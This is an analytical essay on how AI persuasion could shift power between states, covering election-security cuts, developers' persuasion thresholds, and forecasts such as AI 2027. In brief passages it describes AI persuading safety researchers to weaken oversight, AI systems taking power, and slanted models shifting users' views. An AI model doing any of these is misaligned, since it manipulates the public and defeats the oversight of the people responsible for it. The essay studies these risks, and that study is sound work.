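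CISA, the agency that helps states protect their elections, has lost more than 1,000 employees, about a third of its staff, according to ProPublica's *This Cybersecurity Agency Is Supposed to Protect U.S. Elections*. By late April 2026, the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command had not activated the joint Election Security Group they had run for every general and midterm election since 2020. Both said their work against foreign threats continued by other means (Lyngaas 2026, *US cyber team hasn’t been activated yet to protect midterm elections*).

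The administration later tried to rebuild some of this. *Trump admin tries to rebuild election security infrastructure it gutted* (Sneed, Lyngaas and Perez, 2026) describes a plan that CISA sent to Congress in July, less than four months before the vote. In a briefing that month, a CISA official said the agency had too few staff to give states its normal help. Several states had already hired private firms and paid for their own system for sharing warnings. They were confident they could protect their election equipment, but they could not replace the federal agencies' nationwide view of threats. In 2020, that view had helped officials recognise an Iranian operation and explain it to the public before the election.

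No foreign campaign appears to have decided the 2026 midterms. This is only weak evidence that the closed US offices that tracked foreign influence operations were unnecessary, because Russia was busy elsewhere and AI companies did some of the offices' work. The United States will also find fewer foreign operations now that fewer people are looking for them.

Other democracies have set up permanent bodies for this work. In 2021, France created Viginum, an agency that detects foreign interference online. Viginum published an analysis of the Russian group Storm-1516 in May 2025, more than a year before the group's videos appeared in the midterms. Sweden set up its Psychological Defence Agency in 2022. How much interference these bodies prevent is as hard to measure as the effect of the campaigns themselves.

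### Open and closed societies

China, and increasingly Russia, restrict foreign platforms and AI systems, so they can reach people in open societies more easily than open societies can reach people in China or Russia. Open societies also hold competitive elections on known dates, so a foreign government can plan for when a small change in opinion might change policy. Their governments have less power to suppress foreign messages, and the American cuts show that even tracking those messages can become a partisan issue. If these differences matter as much as they seem to, closed states would gain from AI persuasion even if everyone had the same technology.

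Russia's record suggests that easy access is not enough, since researchers have found little effect of its online campaigns on votes.

Closed governments may also have more to lose. Where people hide their opinions, a government can look secure until many of its citizens discover at once that others share their discontent. In November 2022, protests against COVID restrictions spread across Chinese cities within days, and the government dropped most of the restrictions early the next month. The protests help explain why Beijing fears foreign persuasion, though there is no sign that it caused them.

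AI could make censorship harder to enforce. The best open models that run on a home computer's graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A citizen could copy one from a friend's hard drive and run it offline, so that no censor could change or block its answers.

However, many people in closed societies may not look for uncensored information. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools for visiting blocked websites. Access alone had little effect on what the students read. But students whom the researchers also encouraged to read foreign news kept reading it, and their political views changed. Foreign media can even help a closed government. Kern and Hainmueller found in *Opium for the Masses* (2009) that West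 German television made East Germans more satisfied with their own government, apparently because they watched it mainly for entertainment.

In open societies, people can easily hear the other side from sources they trust, a defence that closed societies mostly lack. The experiments with opposing advisers suggest that this defence works best against false claims. But it protects only people who listen to both sides, so committed partisans who get all their news from one side could be nearly as exposed as the audience of a state broadcaster.

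## What capability levels would be needed

AI developers and regulators have tried to define how persuasive an AI system must be before it needs extra safeguards. Their thresholds are a useful starting point for estimating how much capability would shift power between states, although they concern harm to the public rather than advantage over a rival.

### OpenAI's four levels

The most detailed attempt is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It measured a model by the kind of human persuasion it could make almost free:

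| Level | Persuasive ability | What the rules allowed if the model was still at this level after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Matches a low-quality article | Release |
| Medium | Matches an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Release |
| High | Matches "a country-wide change agent" | Further development, but no release |
| Critical | Can "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief that is against their own interest | No further development |

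OpenAI compared a model at its Medium level to a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce, which is close to the view that cheap influence at scale already matters. It thought a model at the Critical level would be "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". It called the levels speculative and expected to revise them.

The gap between OpenAI's Medium and High levels is wide. Leading models now out-argue elite debaters in text, so they are well past Medium, which is set at the persuasiveness of a conversation with a random person. High requires a "change agent", a term OpenAI never defined, and people who have changed whole countries usually had more than good arguments. Lech Wałęsa, for example, led Solidarity, a Polish trade union with about 10 million members in 1981. A model could write speeches as good as his without having a union behind it, so testing the model alone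 could not show whether it had reached High.

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because, it said, the risks do not fit the criteria in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under the framework, OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI added that many of the risks of persuasion need solutions from society as a whole, and that it would continue to prohibit the use of its products for political manipulation and to investigate misuse.

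The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "research category", its term for capabilities it studies because they might cause severe harm later. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best parts of the 2023 framework, since other companies' frameworks lacked it. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

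OpenAI's reasoning fits most known influence operations, which have done nothing close to that much damage, but it fits a rare success less well. Britain's official forecaster expects leaving the European Union to lower the country's long-run productivity by 4 percent, or more than £100 billion a year, so a referendum can have economic effects on the scale OpenAI requires. A foreign state that persuaded a legislature to close an allied naval base could also change the regional balance of power without causing any harm that OpenAI's definition would count.

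OpenAI returned to the subject in 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as one of four major risks. It defines three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. Monitoring lets a developer observe real campaigns with real audiences, but it misses any government that runs an open-weight model itself.

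### Google DeepMind, the European Union and Microsoft

Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Under Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if severe harm could reasonably result.

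DeepMind describes this threshold as exploratory too. For chemical and biological weapons, it also has a lower level that triggers proportionate safeguards when the possible harm is significant but not severe. It has no such level for manipulation, so a model could become steadily more manipulative without triggering any required safeguards until it came close to causing severe harm.

DeepMind's tests are better than its threshold. Google DeepMind (2026) describes tests in which researchers record people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to a group without AI or to one of two groups that talk with a model. The researchers explicitly steer the model towards manipulation in one of these two groups and steer it less explicitly in the other. They then measure attitudes again and give people a chance to act on them. The tests measure how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well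 it succeeds.

DeepMind recommends protecting a model that reaches the threshold against theft by insiders and well-funded non-state groups. It sees no need for stronger security, because manipulation causes harm slowly and societies can defend themselves. That is reasonable if the aim is to protect the public. But a government that wanted an exclusive lead in political skill would worry most about theft by other governments, which this level of security is not mainly designed to stop.

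The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) offers companies that make general-purpose AI (GPAI) a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. It defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed either at the public on a large scale or at people who make important decisions. This explicitly covers elite influence, unlike the American companies' definitions. The Code also treats a model's number of users as a source of risk, so by its standard a slightly slanted assistant with 300 million users might be more dangerous than a highly persuasive model with almost none.

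The code doesn't specify how much distortion is too much. Each company that signs it sets its own risk tiers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of part of the code. For risks with tiers, the company also estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. This can require little, as Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) shows. Microsoft added harmful manipulation to its tracked capabilities after the EU finished the code, but it has set no threshold and says it is still researching how to test for one. Its first round of screening covers skills such as reasoning, planning and software engineering, but doesn't directly test persuasion.

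The European Partnership for Democracy (2025), a network of pro-democracy organisations, criticised the EU's wording as too abstract and wanted the code to name concrete threats, such as deepfake messages and synthetic phone calls that discourage people from voting. Such a list would be easier to enforce. But if it replaced the broader definition, the code might no longer cover a slanted briefing for a minister.

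### Chinese tests on people and on other models

Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed 18 models from Chinese, American and French developers. A model that crosses the framework's yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses the red line, its developer should suspend development or release. The persuasion test measures "significant shifts in human or model opinions through dialogue". Most of the models crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but none crossed the red line.

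This result is weak evidence of national power. A state might use a model's ability to shift opinions in conversation, but the test doesn't show whether the state could reach enough people or whether the shift would last. The definition also counts changes in other models' opinions, not only people's.

The updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers ten newer models. Some of its experiments test whether one model can reverse another's attitude or influence its vote. Researchers can run such tests thousands of times without recruiting human participants, which makes them useful for comparing new models quickly.

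But a model may be persuaded for reasons that don't apply to people. Developers train assistants to be helpful, which can make them too agreeable. The laboratory proposes correcting this "systemic compliance" by training models to keep a consistent position. If the target model gave in because it was compliant, the test may measure that compliance more than the persuader's ability. A minister with instructions from the cabinet would probably be harder to persuade.

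Tests of a model's ability to persuade other models could become more relevant if officials rely on AI assistants to summarise their mail and assess proposals. A foreign government might then try to persuade the assistant instead of the official.

### What the threshold tests miss

OpenAI classed its o1 model as a Medium risk mainly on raters' judgements, a practice Chen and colleagues criticised. Chen and colleagues think Anthropic's tests avoid this mistake, because Anthropic asked people for their opinions before and after they read an argument. But Anthropic seems to have compared AI and human arguments for different claims. If the AI happened to argue for easier claims, it would look more persuasive than it was.

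A well-run experiment can also be a poor guide to politics. The EU code requires "external validity", meaning that test results should be a good proxy for how a model behaves outside the test. Persuasion experiments differ greatly from real politics because participants are usually paid and hear from only one side. A developer could narrow this gap by reporting three more figures: how many people would start the conversation without payment, how much of the effect remains after a month, and how much remains when an equally good model argues the other side. None of these frameworks sets a limit for any of these figures.

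The thresholds also leave out planning and bargaining almost entirely. If a foreign ministry used AI to find better terms for a trade treaty, that use wouldn't distort anyone's beliefs, so it wouldn't reach a manipulation threshold even if it gave the state a real advantage. The EU code lists strategising among the capabilities that can contribute to a risk, but its definition of harmful manipulation doesn't cover honest advice to a government.

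### A ladder of political capability

The ladder below combines the evidence and arguments in this debate. No developer or regulator uses it. The gains in the last column are rough judgements for a state that also has everything in the column before.

| Capability | Reached by late 2026? | Channels it affects most | What else the state needs | Possible gain in national power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
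| Matches ordinary campaign material | Yes | Foreign publics, own population | Reach | Small, mainly savings in money and staff |
| Beats experts in text | Yes | Foreign publics, own population | Reach, good timing | Usually small, but could tip a very close vote |
| Runs a campaign for months with little supervision | Only in part | Foreign publics, own population, harassment of individual officials | Accounts that last, secrecy, reliable feedback | Modest, from steady pressure on several countries at once |
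| Matches top human strategists and has private information | Not shown | Planning and bargaining, elite influence | Access, trust, secrecy | Large, from better terms in many negotiations |
| Clearly exceeds any human team | No | All four | Access, trust, a lead over rivals, control of the AI | Possibly decisive |

Improving from ordinary campaign material to expert persuasion matters less than the difference in skill suggests. In early 2025, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. Later that year, they had about one and a half times the effect of one campaign video. A state would gain more from doubling the number of people who listen than from this improvement, if the effect on each person stayed the same.

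To run a large influence operation alone, an AI system would need to manage a campaign for months. AI systems already write posts and decide when false accounts should comment, but there is no clear public evidence of one running such an operation alone. OpenAI's nearest category is "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, including tricking people when necessary. Microsoft rates a model's autonomy High if it can complete several days' worth of general work, which is far short of managing a campaign for months.

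Political campaigns also give a model worse feedback than programming does. Software either passes a test or fails it, often within seconds, whereas likes and clicks don't show whether a campaign has changed opinions. A state would therefore need to supply the AI with regular surveys from the target country. Experienced managers have limited attention today, but if this worked, the state could run operations in ten countries without ten teams of them.

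**Top-human strategy.** Powerful states and their rivals already employ excellent strategists, so one more would make little difference. An AI that matched those strategists would help mainly because a state could run many copies of it. A country with 150 embassies can't send a top strategist to each, but it could give every ambassador an AI adviser that had read every diplomatic cable and remembered every earlier negotiation. Even if such a system could take over a country from within, as Kastner suggests, it would have less access to the people it needed to influence abroad, and the other side could refuse a bad deal.

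No public test shows that a model has reached this level. Cicero planned well in the board game Diplomacy, while newer models have shown biases in simulated crises. A foreign ministry could run a better test by asking its best diplomats and an AI system to predict, before each negotiation, what the other side would accept. The system would need the same confidential information as the diplomats, because with only public sources it might look worse than it was. Holding that information would also make the system an attractive target for foreign spies.

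A model might be good enough to advise a minister before it can run a campaign alone. Advising takes good judgement about other governments, but it doesn't require maintaining thousands of accounts or working for months without supervision.

**Beyond any human team.** OpenAI's Critical level, at which a system could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, belongs at the top of the capability scale, or even above it. A system could outperform every political team in the world without reaching that level and still be enormously useful, because many negotiations are over how to divide the gains from an agreement that benefits both governments.

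*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) examines the related danger that AI could persuade people in key positions, such as safety researchers at a leading AI company, to weaken the oversight of AI itself. The paper presents five scenarios, with risk estimates from selected researchers. The researchers disagreed widely about which scenarios were riskiest because they had different opinions about how well AI persuasion works in different settings. This disagreement makes it hard to set a threshold for the highest levels. Control of the AI appears in the last row of the table because of these scenarios.

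### Where each view finds the turning point

People who expect a decisive political advantage usually associate it with the highest capability levels. But the plot of *AI 2027* requires only the skill of a typical lobbyist, so a system with as much access as Agent-5 might have a large effect at much lower capability levels.

People who worry about cheap influence think AI becomes strategically significant once it can produce ordinary campaign material at almost no cost. Schroeder and colleagues would be more concerned about AI that can run long campaigns with little supervision, because the swarms they describe depend on accounts that remember earlier conversations and work together. Such swarms would not require AI to be more eloquent than it already is.

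Sceptics doubt that any level of persuasive skill would be strategically significant while people's attention is scarce and governments have strong interests of their own. The finding that AI persuades people better than experts do in text hasn't convinced them, because it concerns people who had already agreed to listen. They would have to reconsider if an AI system repeatedly persuaded governments to give up something valuable for little in return. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption is slow, a ministry would also need years to benefit fully from a top-level AI strategist, even one available tomorrow.

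If power comes from controlling the AI systems people consult, the capability of those systems matters much less. Slanted versions of GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than today's, were enough to change how people divided an imaginary city budget. On this view, the turning point depends on how many of a country's citizens and officials rely on a supplier that another government can direct. A country could reach that point by signing a ten-year contract with such a supplier, even if AI never improved again.

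## How scenarios and forecasts date the point of strategic significance

The best-known forecasts about AI and national power date a general ability, such as doing AI research without human help, rather than political influence itself. They assume that political skill will come with that ability, then describe what governments would do next. Forecasters have plenty of data on how fast AI is improving at software, but very little on whether political skill improves at the same rate or how soon it would change what other countries do.

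### How *AI 2027* got its dates

Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 Looks Like*, tried the method more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He wrote a history of 2022, treated it as if it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and carried on to 2026. He wanted to avoid starting from an ending and working backwards, as most stories do. He admitted he had to make a lot up, and at several points he kept an event he found implausible because he couldn't think of a more plausible one.

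The team behind *AI 2027* worked the same way, one period at a time, then scrapped the result and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out an imagined future as governments and companies, and on feedback from more than 100 people. The steps of the scenario rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Step in the scenario | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Growth in computing power up to 2026 | Extension of past trends |
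| AI that can do any coding task, early 2027 | Measured trend in the length of coding tasks, plus an assumption that it keeps speeding up |
| Superintelligence by the end of 2027 | A model of how AI speeds up research, a survey of AI researchers, and judgement |
| Political skill to match | Inference from general ability |
| Responses of officials and rival states | Tabletop exercises and judgement |

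The coding trend comes from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. That length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI could complete software tasks that take a skilled person years, succeeding 80 percent of the time. The team considers its forecast up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest. It thinks progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than the story describes.

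The year in the title of *AI 2027* is only an approximate forecast. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland says that 2027 was about Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that his median had moved later by publication. The team kept the year because they still saw it as one of the likeliest, and because moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting.

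Lifland also explains why a detailed story shouldn't always follow the most likely path. If an astonishing event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, the best guess for any single month is that it won't happen, but the chance of it happening at least once in three years is about two in three. The team therefore tried not to make the story too normal, and included details it knew were individually unlikely. The story has Agent-5 advising cabinet officials by December 2027, but that date is a story detail, not a forecast.

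Claims about political skill have much less support than claims about coding. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that persuasion and politics are trainable, so superintelligences that beat humans at every trainable skill should "generally get what they want". Like the argument from charisma, this reasoning doesn't show that greater skill would make other governments agree.

The tabletop exercises show how players think governments would react to a very capable AI, but not how persuasive that AI would be, since no player has ever used one. AI Futures Project's *About Us* reports more than 30 runs, each lasting four hours with 8 to 14 people. Past players include AI researchers, congressional staff and journalists. The exercise begins in April 2027 of the scenario, which the group considers the last period that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction, and Agent-3 doesn't start giving political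 advice until June.

### Hacking before persuasion

In *AI 2027*, hacking makes the American government take AI seriously. When OpenBrain presents Agent-2 in February 2027, officials care most about its use in cyberwarfare, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Every run of the tabletop exercise has included cyberattacks, while only some have included an invasion of Taiwan.

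Alexander expects hacking to be one of the first AI skills to matter between states, partly because AI is improving especially fast at coding and partly because hacking requires no laboratory. But he is comparing hacking with bioterrorism, so his reasons don't show that it will matter before persuasion.

AI-enabled hacking could change relations between states before AI persuasion does, even if AI became an expert persuader first. In experiments that began in October 2025, AI was more persuasive than experts in text. Four months later, the AI Futures Project still thought it unclear how good AI systems were at hacking on their own. But a break-in gives the attacker something immediately, such as stolen files or a disabled power station, while persuasion benefits a state only once enough of the right people have been persuaded and acted on it.

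Alexander thinks superpersuasion would speed events up, because an AI could use it to win support for its plans before it had any robots to carry them out. He adds that the story in *AI 2027* wouldn't change much if superpersuasion were impossible. Events could therefore follow the scenario quite closely without confirming its assumptions about persuasion.

### Scoring *What 2026 Looks Like*

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is a better test of the method, because its last year is nearly over and it made bold claims about propaganda. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through it with him. The table compares its claims about influence with events up to December 2026:

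| Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI propaganda increases vastly between 2024 and 2026 | Russian, Chinese and Iranian operators use AI, but most known operations reached few real people | Right about use, no sign of the predicted effect |
| Persuaders use AI to test messages on their audiences | The technology works, but nobody outside knows how much they use it | Unknown |
| AI-enabled censorship grows a lot | Chinese companies improved the models that block political content, while large Western platforms moderated less | Right for China, mostly wrong for the West |
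| Highly partisan AIs create filter bubbles | Musk's company tried to shift Grok's politics, with limited success | Mostly wrong |
| Western liberals and conservatives use separate sets of technology by 2026 | Bluesky and Truth Social each lean one way, but X still has many left-wing users | Wrong |
| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts in 2025 | Cicero did well in 2022 against people who didn't know it was a machine | Early, with that reservation |
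| Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots in 2026 | More than a billion people use AI | Right, and too low |

Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed" on propaganda. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had said much the same in April 2025.

He was roughly right about the technology but mostly wrong about its effect on politics. He foresaw that models would reason by writing out intermediate steps, that the United States would restrict chip exports, and that training runs would cost $100 million. This is only one essay, but it is direct evidence that a good forecast of capability can lead to a poor forecast of political influence. In a 2020 post on persuasion tools, hosted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, he had predicted slow progress and improving defences, and that forecast has held up better.

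This is partly because he assumed a political trend would continue, and it reversed. In 2021 he thought many technology companies were using their moderation rules to favour the left. He expected them to do this more effectively with AI, and expected the right to build its own platforms in response. Instead the companies moderated less and some came to support Donald Trump, which nobody could have predicted by measuring AI's abilities.

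Kokotajlo used to say that governments and parties had been slower to misuse the technology than he feared, but he is no longer sure. He thinks the real effect of AI propaganda could be exactly as big as he predicted or close to nothing, and he can't tell which because the people who run fake accounts don't publish their results. The forecast should have specified a measurable outcome, since he can't score it five years later.

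Kokotajlo and Collier also disagree about how to detect a slanted chatbot. Collier thinks developers have found it hard to give models a political slant, even when they wanted to. A Chinese developer told her that the party line is a crude outer layer and the models underneath reflect much the same training data as everyone else's. Kokotajlo replies that a competent company would add only a very slight tilt, which would be visible in users' behaviour but not in any single answer. He doesn't think companies are doing this. They would have to measure whether each user's views had moved and then train the model on the result, which he considers a substantial technical problem.

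The reward model in *Levers* solved that problem on a small scale, but its data came from people who had agreed to take part in a study. A company that kept asking its customers about their politics would soon attract attention.

### Grades and new dates for *AI 2027*

Only the scenario's earliest predictions can be checked so far. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace on measurable quantities, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than predicted, but the best score on a well-known test of software engineering was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, below the predicted 85 percent.

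The grading covers computing power, benchmarks, revenue, hacking and biological weapons, but not persuasion or political influence. There was little to grade on those because the scenario's political story is set in 2027. The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but the group judged the leading American company to be at most two months ahead of the next. With a lead that short, a government that hoped to have the best political AI to itself would have very little time to use it.

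In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways of estimating when AI will be able to replace programmers. One uses how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and the other uses revenue. The update put progress at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

The forecasts then changed sharply. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported on 5 November that AI progress there was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's model had put the chance of this at less than 4 percent.

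The update's unanimous forecast is now a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. It defines this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Its different methods gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. It also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. As recently as April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median for the easier step of replacing programmers at mid-2028.

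Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted it, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and complains that people who argue about timelines are often dating different things.

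### Why a date for AI research isn't a date for influence

METR measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, which are common in AI research but rare in politics. An AI system could therefore replace a company's researchers and still be a mediocre judge of what a coalition government will accept. The broader milestone, AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, includes the work of diplomats and campaign managers. But a government would still need access to the people it wanted to influence, and their trust, as in the upper rows of the capability ladder.

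A government would also need a lead over its rivals. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself. The American and Chinese governments might then have excellent political advice from AI within months of each other.

An example with two invented numbers shows how much these other steps matter. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028, which is in the middle of the forecast range. If that happens, suppose there is a 30 percent chance that one government has such AI to itself for a year, and, if it does, a 20 percent chance that it wins a major concession by persuasion or bargaining alone. The chance of all three is 3 percent. Someone who expects a comfortable American lead would choose higher values for the two invented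 numbers. The argument about political advantage is mostly about those two numbers, and a forecast of AI research doesn't provide them.

If influence depends on cheap messages or control of AI assistants, it could also come before either milestone. Faster AI research matters most to people who think political AI must be far better than any human team to matter strategically. If they are right, automated research could produce such a system within a year or two of the first superhuman AI researcher, leaving governments little time to prepare.

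Some of the November warnings named a political outcome. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be "overthrown". The magazine calls this view an outlier. Christiano is concerned that AI systems will take power for themselves, which would leave no state with an advantage.

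### Scenarios with other assumptions

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers policymakers five scenarios, each with two endings. They differ in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete. The scenarios are meant for testing policies against a range of futures, so their dates follow from the assumptions and aren't predictions.

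Persuasion appears in one ending of the scenario called "Plateau", in which progress slows. In late 2027 an American company releases an open-weight model that is very persuasive and good at finding software flaws. The company withholds the software that would turn the model into a reliable agent and adds safeguards against retraining, but a group of researchers breaks them by December. A wave of automated hacking follows, and disinformation campaigns flourish amid the chaos. Trust in online news falls, and the gap between generations widens.

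Nobody in this ending gains a lasting political advantage. The disinformation is a side effect of a hacking crisis, and governments respond mainly with cyber defences and a ban on publishing large models. This is a believable picture of what would happen if everyone got a persuasive model at once. "Plateau" also has progress levelling off by late 2026, which looks less believable now that METR has found it speeding up.

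Scenarios also differ over whether open-weight models keep up with the leading companies' models. Alexander wrote in 2025 that the leading companies were a year or two ahead of the best open models, and *AI 2027* assumes they stay that far ahead. Since the scenario's jump to superintelligence takes only about a year, open models come too late to act as a check. Epoch AI now puts the gap at about four months. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted human-level AI by 2027 and an American race with China, made a similar assumption. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's major predictions and finds three on track and one, that open models would fade, clearly wrong.

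A four-month gap weakens the case for exclusive political AI, though perhaps not by much if progress keeps accelerating. Such a gap matters little when models improve slowly, but if AI research speeds up tenfold, four months could be the difference between a good adviser and one that no human team can match.

### What forecasters ask

Public forecasting surveys have the same emphasis as the scenarios. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that tracks a view of the world close to that of *AI 2027*, in which automated research leads to a surge in capability. The 2026 survey, which the AI Futures Project announced in January, asks about benchmark scores, revenues, the speed-up from AI and public opinion, though polls can't show whether AI caused a change in opinion.

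A forecast about the 2026 midterms shows how difficult it is to establish that an issue changed an election result. The State of AI Report, which is published by investors, ends each edition with dated predictions that are later graded. One edition predicted that opposition to data centres would become an issue in the campaign and affect the results. According to the report's *Predictions*, the first part came true, but the forecast earned only partial credit because of the second. News coverage is enough to show what candidates are arguing about, but showing that an issue changed the result requires an estimate of how people would have voted without it.

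A usable forecast about AI influence therefore needs a named outcome, a threshold, a date and an agreed way to establish the cause. "AI will transform diplomacy by 2030" has only a date. The following question has all four:

> Will a foreign state's influence operation, in which AI writes most of the messages, change the winner of a national election or the result of a national referendum before 1 January 2030? The answer is yes if, by 1 January 2034, two independent research teams have each compared voters exposed to the operation with similar voters who weren't, and estimated an effect large enough to reverse the result.

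Tying the threshold to the margin is better than using a fixed number of points, because an effect of half a point would have decided Moldova's 2024 referendum but made no difference in most elections. Requiring a comparison between groups of voters rules out the weakest evidence, such as view counts and losing candidates' claims.

But the question would probably resolve to "no" even if such an operation succeeded, because the effects of influence operations are hard to establish. Four years may also be too short for the research, since the study of Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016 appeared in 2023. Whoever runs the question could add a third answer, "unknown", for a suspicious result that nobody managed to study. Forecasters would then have to estimate separately how likely such an operation is to work and how likely anyone is to prove it.

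The wording about AI is also weak, because almost every influence operation will probably use AI to write its messages by 2030. A "yes" might therefore show only that foreign interference can work, as it sometimes did before AI. To credit AI with the result, researchers would have to estimate what the same government could have achieved with human writers and the same budget.

The question also doesn't cover officials and negotiations, where AI might matter more than in elections. A companion question could be whether, by a given date, an official inquiry will find that a government changed a decision because of advice from an AI system that a foreign state had tampered with. Investigators can read internal documents and question the people involved, so they could establish the cause better than a study of voters can. But governments don't like to publish such findings, and a government that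 had been deceived might never find out.
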